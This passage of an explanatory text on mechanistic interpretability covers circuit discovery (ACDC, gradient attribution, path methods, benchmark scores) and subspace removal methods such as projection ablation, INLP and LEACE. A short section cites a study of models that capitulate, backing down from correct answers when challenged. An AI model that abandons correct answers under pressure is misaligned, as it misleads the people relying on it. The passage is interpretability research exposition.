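A model might follow the formula by first calculating Bᴰ, then dividing N by it, rounding down and taking the remainder. Linear probes on the stream at the token that gives D recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N / Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. A regression on N, B and D themselves reached only 0.25 and 0.50, respectively. These results don't by themselves show that the model calculates the quotient at this token and sends it to the positions where it writes the answer, because probes also recovered much of this information from the same networks before any training.

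Darade and Thorat blocked attention along the route from the D token to the answer positions in different sets of layers. Blocking layers 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 73.08%, blocking layers 2 to 9 lowered it to 91.04%, and blocking all ten lowered it to 32.06%. Blocking all ten layers lowered accuracy by 68 points, more than the 36 points from adding the separate losses of 27 and 9. The early and late layers are therefore partly redundant: each group can make up for some of the loss of the other.

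They then replaced what the route carries by having the answer positions read the D token's keys and values from a second prompt, which differed from the first in only one of the three numbers. The rest of the input and the D token's own stream stayed the same.

| Number that differs in the second prompt | Outputs matching the original answer | Outputs matching the second prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
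| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

Changing N or B did not change the answer, as it should have if the answer positions had been using a quotient from this route. The route carries only the digit position, although the stream at the D token also contains information about the quotient. The patches are needed to show what the model uses the route for, because blocking it shows only that the model needs it.

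Patching layer 1 alone with a different D switched 67.63% of answers on average, ranging from 42.72% in one model to 81.13% in another, so no single layer carries all the information. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention routes that could do the task. A set with about a fifth of the candidate connections had 93.40% accuracy. In that set, N, B and D reached the answer positions by mostly separate routes. Darade and Thorat did not analyse the computation at the answer positions, so the models may still calculate a quotient there.

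### Why nobody tests every path

In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip attention, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through the model's 12 layers, even without distinguishing token positions or a head's three inputs.

The number of connections between pairs of components grows much more slowly than the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, which together with the input and output form fewer than 12,500 pairs. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers of 64 heads, has about 13.5 million pairs but around 10¹⁶⁹ paths. Most automated methods therefore score connections, called edges, rather than complete paths.

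Ranking whole heads takes even less compute. For the number-range prompts described earlier, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured each head's effect separately and added heads to the circuit in order, starting with the largest effect. Two heads in GPT-2 small explained 72.8% of the effect, and eight explained 98.0%. They also built circuits this way in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 1,200 heads. But because this method measures each head separately, it ranks a head near the bottom if another head holds the same information.

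### Searching edge by edge

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which automates the backward trace. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, the algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces what the sender passes to the receiver with a counterfactual value and measures the change in the output, usually by KL divergence. If the change is below a chosen threshold, the algorithm removes the edge for the rest of the search. The remaining edges form the circuit.

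ACDC recovered most of the known circuits its developers tested it on. However, it needs at least one model run per edge, and because it removes edges one at a time, its result depends on the order of removal when there is redundancy. In the earlier example, heads A and B both write 1, and the output is min(1, A + B). If the search tests A first, it removes A, because B is enough to keep the output at 1. It then keeps B, because removing it too would lower the output to 0. If it tests B first, it removes B and keeps A. Either circuit reproduces the output but omits one of the two redundant heads.

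An experiment with real models is consistent with this problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence, but the token frequency varied. The circuits had different edges and were larger for rare tokens, which might suggest separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

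However, the edges specific to one frequency range also helped on the other ranges. In all models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most ranges were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same frequency range produced different circuits that did the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many equivalent circuits. To check their tests, they trained small models that demonstrably used different components for two rules, and the tests detected the difference. The tests would still have missed very small effects, and they did not cover differences between token positions or within a component.

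They also found that scores depend heavily on which edges the test leaves intact. Some studies keep every outgoing edge of a component once any of its edges is in the circuit. Doing so raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges ACDC had selected.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching avoids a separate run for each edge. A gradient measures how fast the logit difference changes when one slightly changes an activation. The method multiplies it by the change that the patch would make:

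Estimated effect = (sender's counterfactual output − its original output) · gradient at the receiver's input

One run on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every edge. The product for each edge is the estimated change in the logit difference, so a negative value means that the patch is estimated to lower the logit difference.

The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly. In the example with heads A and B, their sum is 2, and a small change to that sum doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero for both heads. Exact patching of either head alone also has no effect on the output.

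Integrated gradients can help here by averaging the gradient at points between the counterfactual and the original prompt, instead of measuring it only at the original. Suppose A and B rise together from 0 to 1. The output rises with them until their sum reaches 1 and then stops. Each head's gradient is therefore 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, an average of 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 1 gives each head a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the true joint effect. This requires changing both heads together, and in a real network the result is still an approximation based on a few points.

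Later methods change how the gradient is calculated. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) adjusts the backward pass to account for interactions between components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces integrated gradients with RelP, which blocks gradients through some parts of the model, and reports that RelP also works well for edges in Llama 3.1. Attribution methods still sometimes give different results, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) traces most of the differences to MLPs.

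### Following complete paths

Two recent methods return to complete paths. Patching the edge between two MLPs changes the second MLP's output, and every later component can then react. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), pass the change along one path only. For a path through components a, b and c, they calculate

Δa = fₐ(x′ₐ) − fₐ(xₐ)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

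Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

and add Δc to the final stream. Here x is each component's original input and x′ₐ is the counterfactual input to the first component. In the two-block example used to define path patching, the change through f₀ and then f₁ is max(0, 1 − 1) − max(0, 3 − 1) = −2, the same loss of 2 as when only x₃ changes.

To limit the number of paths, the search starts at the logits and extends a partial path backwards only if its effect is above a threshold. Brunello and colleagues assume that a complete path has at most the effect of the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when paths cancel. If two paths that share an ending have effects of +1 and −1, the ending appears to have no effect and the search drops both.

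Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, instead split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 terms that add up to its output. An MLP responds to the sum of its inputs, so they write

MLP(attention + x) = MLP(attention) + MLP(x) + compensation

Suppose the MLP is max(0, a − 1), the attention output is 2 and x is 1. The MLP outputs 2 for their sum, 1 for the attention output alone and 0 for x alone, so the compensation is 1. This half of the output depends on both inputs together, so it belongs to neither path. For skills such as induction, removing the identified paths almost always changed the model's answer, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. However, the candidate paths come from circuits that ACDC has already pruned, so a redundant path may be missing from the start.

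### Comparing the methods

*MIB* provides a common test for methods that locate circuits. It scores a circuit C by how much of the full model's logit difference m it recovers, compared with a model in which everything is ablated:

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

A researcher measures this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plots it against size. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. A higher CPR means the circuits do the task better, and CPR can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that push the model away from the right answer. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1. A CMD closer to 0 means the circuits behave more like the full model, including the effects of those components.

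Brunello and colleagues report these scores for GPT-2 small and for Qwen-2.5, which has 0.5 billion parameters:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small: CPR / CMD | IOI, Qwen-2.5: CPR / CMD | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5: CPR / CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
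| With integrated gradients | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| Isolating Path Effects | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

Following complete paths worked about as well as exact edge patching on GPT-2 small, but little better than choosing edges at random on Qwen-2.5. Brunello and colleagues suggest that the method found too few edges in this deeper model and would need a lower threshold, which would make the search slower.

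The gradient estimates did better than exact patching on Qwen-2.5 by CMD, and on IOI integrated gradients also had the higher CPR, even though these methods only approximate the effects that exact patching measures. Redundancy could be part of the reason, though the benchmark doesn't test this. An edge with a parallel copy can have no effect when patched alone and still receive a score from integrated gradients.

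The scores also give little information about very small circuits. Because the area is measured over the share of edges, circuits with at most 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of it. In a separate test of recovering a known circuit, Isolating Path Effects found 97.5% of the components in the original study's IOI circuit but only 47.6% of its edges.

### Models with billions of parameters

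In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba used the backward trace to decide which attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B to keep unchanged. They wanted to replace most of the heads with a form of attention that needs less computation but loses more detail over long texts. They patched each head while freezing later attention outputs, so that other heads could not compensate. They then traced which earlier heads act through the important ones, and repeated the step with the newly found heads as receivers. For retrieving information from long texts, they found no new contributions after about two rounds.

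Tan and colleagues kept full attention only in the highest-ranked heads and trained the altered model further. With one full-attention head for every seven that used less computation, the model matched the long-text performance of a design that kept full attention in one of every four layers. This is evidence that the ranking is useful in practice, though the extra training could have let other heads take over lost functions.

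*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) is an early study of a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It examines how the model answers multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the right option. Chinchilla scored 68% on this task, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

Lieberum and colleagues calculated each component's direct effect on the correct letter's logit rather than tracing every path. They used a single run per prompt and averaged the effects over 128 prompts. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. Patching these 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

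They then measured the total effect of each of the 45 and found that it matched the direct effect only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They had no satisfying explanation for this. Head 18 in layer 24 had a large total effect, mostly through its influence on other heads, so a ranking by direct effect alone would have understated its importance. It moves information from the text of the right option to the last token, where later heads use it in their queries to find the right letter. It plays a role similar to the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small.

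Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, extended this kind of analysis to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. The method replaces the MLPs with features trained to reproduce their outputs, and adds error terms for what the features miss. It holds the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt. Each feature's direct effect on a later one is then linear, so researchers can calculate the connections without patching each one. But because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why a head attends where it does. It would leave out influence through queries and keys, which is how the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small and head 18 in Chinchilla have most of their effect.

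## Projection ablation: removing one subspace

In path patching, the researcher chooses which components to patch, so if several heads write the same name, the researcher has to think of patching them together. Projection ablation targets the name itself. If all of these heads write it along the same direction in the residual stream, a single projection removes it, and the researcher doesn't need to know which heads they are.

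### The projection formula

Let the columns of U be unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the subspace. We want a new vector x′ that has no part in the subspace and is otherwise as close to x as possible. Write the change as Uc + w, where w is at right angles to the subspace. Since UᵀU is the identity matrix and Uᵀw = 0,

Uᵀx′ = Uᵀ(x − Uc − w) = Uᵀx − c

This has to be zero, so c = Uᵀx. The condition doesn't restrict w, and the smallest change has w = 0. The result is

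x′ = x − UUᵀx

The new vector has a coordinate of zero along every direction in the subspace, and zero may be as unusual a value here as it is for a whole head. If m is the mean activation over some reference prompts, we can instead require Uᵀx′ = Uᵀm. The same steps then give the mean-preserving form:

x′ = x − UUᵀ(x − m)

In the earlier example, x = (4, 2) and u = (0.6, 0.8), and the plain projection leaves (1.6, −1.2). If the mean m is (3, 4), its coordinate along u is 5. The difference x − m = (1, −2) has a coordinate of −1 along u, so the mean-preserving projection gives (4, 2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (4.6, 2.8). Both results keep the original coordinate of 2 along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to u. Along u, the plain version leaves 0 and the mean-preserving version leaves 5. If activations normally lie between 4 and 6 along u, both versions remove the information about where in that range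 a prompt's activation falls, but only the mean-preserving version leaves a value within the range.

The columns of U must be perpendicular, but directions found for separate concepts usually aren't. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (1, 1) leaves (0, 1). Then removing (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which again has a component along (1, 0). To remove both directions, one first replaces them with perpendicular vectors that span the same subspace. Here the two directions span the whole plane, so removing both should leave (0, 0).

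### One kind of content from every writer

Zeroing a head removes its entire output, whereas projecting a subspace out of the residual stream removes only the part of every component's output that lies in that subspace. The stream is the sum of these outputs, x = Σᵢ hᵢ, so UUᵀx = Σᵢ UUᵀhᵢ. Projecting the stream is therefore the same as projecting each output separately.

For the same reason, one can remove the subspace from a single head's output by replacing hⱼ with hⱼ − UUᵀhⱼ. To confine the change to one route, one subtracts UUᵀhⱼ only from the input of a chosen receiver and leaves the stream that other components read unchanged. This is a path patch whose replacement value is the sender's output without its part in the subspace.

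The toy model used to explain self-repair shows how these choices differ. Head A writes 2 along u, head B writes 1, and head C makes up 70% of any shortfall by reading the input, which lies outside u.

| Intervention | Signal along u that C reads | C writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Zero head A | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Remove u from A's output on the route to C only | 1 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
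| Remove u from the stream once, before C | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Remove u before C and at every later point | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |

A single projection before C deletes what both A and B wrote, which zeroing either head alone can't do. The output falls only from 3 to 2.1, because C computes the missing signal again. Projecting at every later point also deletes what C writes, and the output falls to 0.

Projection therefore works despite redundancy when the redundant components all write to the removed subspace, but it misses copies in other subspaces. If B wrote along a perpendicular direction v, and the output depended on both directions, removing u would leave B's copy in place. A later component can also recompute the information after the projection. Projecting again after that component removes the new copy only if it lies in the chosen subspace.

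The last row of the table is also easy to misread. The toy model's output is the signal along u, so projecting out u at the end would set the output to 0 whatever the heads did. The same happens in a language model if the subspace contains the direction the unembedding uses to read the answer and the projection reaches the final stream.

To prevent recomputation, researchers project out the subspace at several points in each layer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of eight models that back down from their answers, removes the capitulation direction at every layer's input, between its attention heads and MLP, and at its output. This broad intervention can also change the answer a model gives before anyone challenges it, so the study compares each model with and without the projection only on questions that both versions answered correctly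 at first.

### Choosing the subspace

The simplest choice of direction is the difference between the mean activation over prompts that have some property and the mean over prompts that lack it. An alternative is to train a linear probe and use its weights as the direction.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) compares five ways of finding a sentiment direction, using short film reviews with positive or negative adjectives. The five directions are the difference of means, the probe direction, the line between the centres of two clusters, the direction of greatest variance, and a direction trained so that patching along it changes the model's answer. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference of means and the probe direction had a cosine similarity of 0.991. The least similar pair had a similarity of 0.726, while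 a random direction had at most 0.024 with any of the five.

But similar directions can have quite different effects. When Tigges and colleagues patched Pythia-1.4B on real film reviews along the direction from each method, the logit difference moved by 17.8% for the direction of greatest variance, 27.5% for the difference of means, 30.8% for the probe and 47.0% for the trained direction. The trained direction has an advantage because it is trained to change the output, but this training also creates a risk, discussed in the next section.

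*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes how rescaling a probe's weights can produce a direction that carries little of the activation. Researchers often divide each entry of the activations by its standard deviation before training a probe. To apply the probe's direction to the original activations, they have to divide its weights by the same standard deviations. Suppose two entries have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 and the probe gives both a weight of 1. In the original units, the weights are 0.1 and 10, so the direction points almost entirely along the entry that barely varies, and projecting it out removes very little. Jiang found such a case in Mamba-130M, a pretrained recurrent model, where one probe's direction carried no more of the activation than a random direction did, and removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.02%.

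A probe for a property with many classes has one weight vector per class. Stacking these vectors in a matrix and taking its leading singular vectors gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the probe responds to them. These directions span a subspace whose dimension is the number of directions kept. The leading principal components of the activations also span a subspace, but they are ordered by how much the activations vary along them rather than by how strongly the probe responds.

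Unembedding directions require no training data. In the IOI task, the choice between the two names depends only on the final stream's component along w_right − w_wrong. Unembedding directions work best near the end of the model, because earlier layers may represent the same name along other directions that later layers transform.

### Removing directions until no probe works

A probe may use only one of several directions from which the same property is readable. Jiang gives a minimal example in which a property y appears twice in an activation h = (y, y) and the probe reads the first entry. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first entry, even though the information is still there, and stays the same if it uses the second. Projecting out the difference of means would work better in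 this example, because it points along (1, 1) and removing it deletes both copies.

Jiang checked for surviving copies by training a new probe after each projection. The models were small and tracked properties such as the nesting depth of brackets or whether a string had an odd number of ones so far. In a transformer tracking bracket depth, the original probe scored 1.000 before the projection and the new probe scored 1.000 after it. Across 60 combinations of task, architecture and random seed, 58 of the new probes were within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

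Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) builds on this check. It trains a linear probe, projects out the probe's directions, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe does better than always guessing the most common class. U then spans all the removed directions. On the odd-or-even task and a task about combining permutations, removing one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the full INLP subspace eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten task-architecture combinations. Removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%.

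Results for the tenth combination, Mamba on the odd-or-even task, varied greatly between seeds. In one run, 23 projections reduced the accuracy of new probes to 51.4% (chance is 50%), but the model still solved the task. It could have used a nonlinear encoding that no linear probe can read.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced this use of INLP to test whether BERT needs grammatical information to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the last layer's activations and passed the result to the part of the model that predicts the word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead. BERT's accuracy without removal was 94.1% on the data for the first three properties in the table and 94.0% on the data for the others.

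| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
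| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In the first row, removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points. But this left only 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing random directions as a control lowered accuracy nearly as much. The third row is better evidence because removing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5.

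Probes could also detect phrase boundaries with more than 80% accuracy, yet removing the boundary information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this information in earlier layers and no longer needs it in the last one. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt word prediction.

INLP can also remove information that merely correlates with the property, and removing random directions doesn't control for this. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the ablated model the correct labels as an extra input and retrained its final step. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the missing label information could account for the earlier drop in accuracy. For grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 73.8%, which suggests that the projection had also removed other information.

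### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated projections with a single formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which reverses the rescaling. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ contains the covariance of each entry of the activation with each class label. If the activations already vary equally in all directions, W has no effect on the result and the formula becomes the mean-preserving projection above.

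The whitening in LEACE matters when the activation's entries are correlated. Suppose z is the property to remove and the activation is (z + n, n), where z and n are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Only the first entry covaries with z. An orthogonal projection sets that entry to zero and leaves (0, n), which removes a copy of n along with z. LEACE takes the difference between the first and second entries, which is z, and subtracts it from the first entry, leaving (n, n). For z = 1 and n = 1, the activation (2, 1) becomes (0, 1) under the orthogonal projection and (1, 1) under LEACE. The mean squared change over the distribution is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE.

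Belrose and colleagues prove that, after this edit, no linear predictor of the class can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction. This holds for every loss that is convex in the prediction, including the cross-entropy loss used in logistic regression. They show that the guarantee is equivalent to all classes having the same mean activation, which the edit ensures. Among all edits that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE achieves this with the smallest mean squared change.

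The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one class consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the two entries identifies the class, and an MLP can calculate that product. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even a linear score can retain some information if it is judged by ranking instead of a convex loss. For example, if one class has scores of −1, −1 and 2 and the other always scores 0, the means are equal, but a member of the second class outranks a random member of the first class two thirds of the time.

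For a property with two classes, LEACE removes at most one direction, whereas INLP removed 22 and 36 for the phrase boundaries. Belrose and colleagues also repeated the BERT experiment layer by layer with 18 parts of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and a probe could still do better than guessing the most common class. Removal did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the choice of method affects where the model seems to use the information.

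Because LEACE changes activations so little, one can apply it at every layer without making the output incoherent. The erasures have to be fitted in layer order, since removing a concept at one layer changes the activations at the next, and directions calculated from the intact model may no longer match the concept. Belrose and colleagues used this method to remove part-of-speech information from the input to every layer. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting with word frequencies alone.

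| Model | Intact | Random subspaces removed | Parts of speech removed | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Removing random subspaces of the same rank had almost no effect, so the damage depends on which directions are removed. But Pythia-12B did worse than a baseline that uses only word frequencies, which a model that had lost only its grammatical categories should at least match. Part of the loss must therefore come from other damage, perhaps because dozens of successive edits produce activations that the later layers can't process normally. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations did more damage in all seven models tested, with a loss of 3.24 for LLaMA-7B.

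### What a random subspace controls for

The effect of removing a subspace depends on its size as well as its direction. In Jiang's bracket task, INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in 128-dimensional activations. Removing them eliminated 93% of the transformer's accuracy above chance, but removing 100 random directions also eliminated 59%. The difference was much clearer with 32 directions, where the loss was 83% for INLP and 4% for random directions. Jiang therefore compares subspaces of the same size across models instead of letting the number of directions vary by model.

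In larger models, a random direction can be too weak a comparison. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tested 472 concept-model pairs, with ten random directions for each. Projecting out the concept's direction reduced the separation between prompts with and without the concept about 2,550 times as much as projecting out a typical random direction. This shows that removing just any direction does not have the same effect. But in a space with d dimensions, the squared overlap between a random unit vector and any fixed direction averages 1/d, so geometry alone would give a ratio in the thousands for a stream with several thousand entries. The experiment also measures how well the activations separate the concept, not how the model behaves. Projecting out the concept's direction reduces that separation almost by construction.

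A stricter control removes a direction that researchers had reason to consider. The capitulation study also removes a direction from a model in which that direction had failed the study's validation checks. If removing it also changed the model's behaviour, the effect would be a general disturbance rather than the loss of a specific mechanism.

Removing a random direction sometimes has a larger effect than removing the direction being studied. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) removed a direction associated with preferences from Gemma-3-27B, whose residual stream has 5,376 entries. This left 98% to 99% of the model's choices unchanged, even when the ablated layers included the one where adding the direction changed choices most. Removing a random direction at the same layers left 75% to 96% unchanged.

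The study's preferred explanation is that the model spreads the choice over many directions, some of which a random projection disturbs. It also considers that removing any single direction may be too small a change, but this is hard to reconcile with the effect of removing random ones. Another possibility is that plain projection removes part of a large constant in the residual stream. A random direction always overlaps with this constant to some extent, whereas a direction fitted to tell options apart may hardly do so. Repeating the experiment with mean-preserving projection would test this.

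*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small model with a 64-dimensional stream. Removing the subspaces from which probes read nesting depth and distance had almost no effect on behaviour, while removing random subspaces of the same size had a much larger effect. But when the projection was confined to the queries and keys of the attention layer, removing 8, 16 or 32 probe-aligned dimensions lowered the attention to the most recent unclosed bracket by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89 respectively.

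Projecting the stream removes only what the subspace contributed to a query, while projecting the query itself also removes anything the rest of the stream contributed along the same query directions, including copies from other subspaces. The stronger effect of projecting the query may therefore come from more complete removal rather than from a special role for the probe's subspace.

### Sentiment at words and at commas

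Tigges and colleagues applied the projection at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8B. They used film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the trained sentiment direction lowered the logit difference by 71% and accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

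Tigges and colleagues then removed the direction only at commas, which have no sentiment of their own. The logit difference fell by 18% and accuracy by 18 points. This was nearly half of the accuracy lost in the full ablation, but only a quarter of the loss in logit difference. When they instead replaced the commas' entire activations with their mean, the losses were almost the same, at 17% and 19 points. So nearly all the task-relevant information at the commas seems to lie along that one direction.

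A separate patching experiment shows how the model divides the information between words and punctuation. In stories with clauses such as "John hates parties," the researchers replaced the values that later heads read from each clause with those from a clause of the opposite sentiment. They froze the attention patterns so that the heads could not attend to other tokens instead. Patching the words but not the commas lowered the logit difference by 38%, patching only the commas by 37%, and patching both by 75%. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each clause, the full stop at its end had 1.15 times the effect of the words before it, up from 0.29 times with no added text.

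The choice of subspace doesn't address this form of redundancy. A projection applied only at the adjectives would miss the copy that the model has already moved to the comma, even though the direction is the same at both places. Even the full ablation left 29% of the logit difference. Tigges and colleagues suspect that their account misses some circuitry, possibly because information is spread over other directions or because of self-repair.

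### Keeping only selected directions of one head

Projection can also keep the part of an output that lies in a subspace and discard the rest. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues used this in *Copy Suppression* (2023) to test an account of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the correct name's logit in the IOI task.

"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" proposes that head 10.7 does the same job throughout ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable. The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

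To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues split its output into one term for each token it reads from. They kept only the part of each term along that token's own unembedding direction, and only if it lowered the token's logit. If t is the term and u the direction, the replacement is

t′ = (u · t)u if u · t < 0, and 0 otherwise

In a second restriction, they replaced the terms from most tokens with their means and left intact only the 5% that the model was already predicting most strongly. They compared the resulting predictions with those after mean-ablating the head's direct effect:

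Effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the restricted head) / (divergence with the head mean-ablated)

Divergence here is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. If mean ablation caused a divergence of 0.10 and the restricted head caused 0.02, the account would explain 80% of the head's effect. On web text, restricting only the directions kept 81.1% of the effect, and restricting only the tokens kept 95.2%. Restricting both kept 76.9% overall and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head matters most. Most of the head's direct effect therefore comes from lowering the logits of tokens it attends to, although the account doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

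The same study confined a projection to one route to find what triggers self-repair. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39% of the repair after the IOI name movers are ablated, and the backup name movers account for much of the rest. If these heads detect that another head has already copied "Mary" by reading along the token's unembedding direction, removing that direction from their input should activate them.

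McDougall and colleagues removed the subspace from the outputs of the name movers and head 10.7, but only where those outputs enter the queries of later heads, and froze the normalisation. Most backup heads barely changed their contribution. The researchers conclude that the signal lies mainly in the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the subspace, and further analysis of the attention scores supports this. Without that analysis, the small effect would be ambiguous, because Gupta and colleagues found backup heads that barely responded even when all of the retrieval heads' output was missing from their input.

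### Subspaces that change from token to token

The direction kept in the copy-suppression study depends on the token, so no fixed U describes it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also use token-dependent directions, which they remove in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculate the direction at every layer along which a small change most affects that token's logit at the current or later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. This direction resembles the token's unembedding direction but accounts for the layers between that layer and the output.

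These vectors outnumber the stream's dimensions and may span all of it, in which case projecting them all out would leave nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore study combinations of a few vectors, usually at most 25 with non-negative weights, and call the set of such combinations the J-space, which isn't a linear subspace. To suppress it, they find the ten most active vectors at each token position, across a band of layers, and remove the stream's projection onto each. This is projection ablation with a different subspace at each position and layer.

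They leave out the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, because otherwise the projection could delete the answer directly, as in the last row of the toy model's table. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude still interacted normally under this ablation but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Gurnee and colleagues report that it spoke fluently but did worse at complex internal reasoning. The method selects the most active vectors, so it removes more of the stream than removing ten random directions would. A fair control would remove other directions that are equally active.

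One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues measures later recomputation directly. It uses prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where the model has to infer "spider" without saying it. They calculated a direction for each unspoken concept from average activations and split it into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder outside. Swapping the inside part for that of another concept, such as an ant, changed the answer accordingly on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%.

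They then repeated the second exchange while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had depended on later layers writing the new concept back into the J-space, much as head C restores the signal along u. A single projection at an early layer would not have revealed this dependence.

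## When a subspace intervention works for the wrong reason

A search for a subspace that changes the output as expected when altered can find one that the model doesn't normally use, and the intervention will still look successful.

### Distributed alignment search

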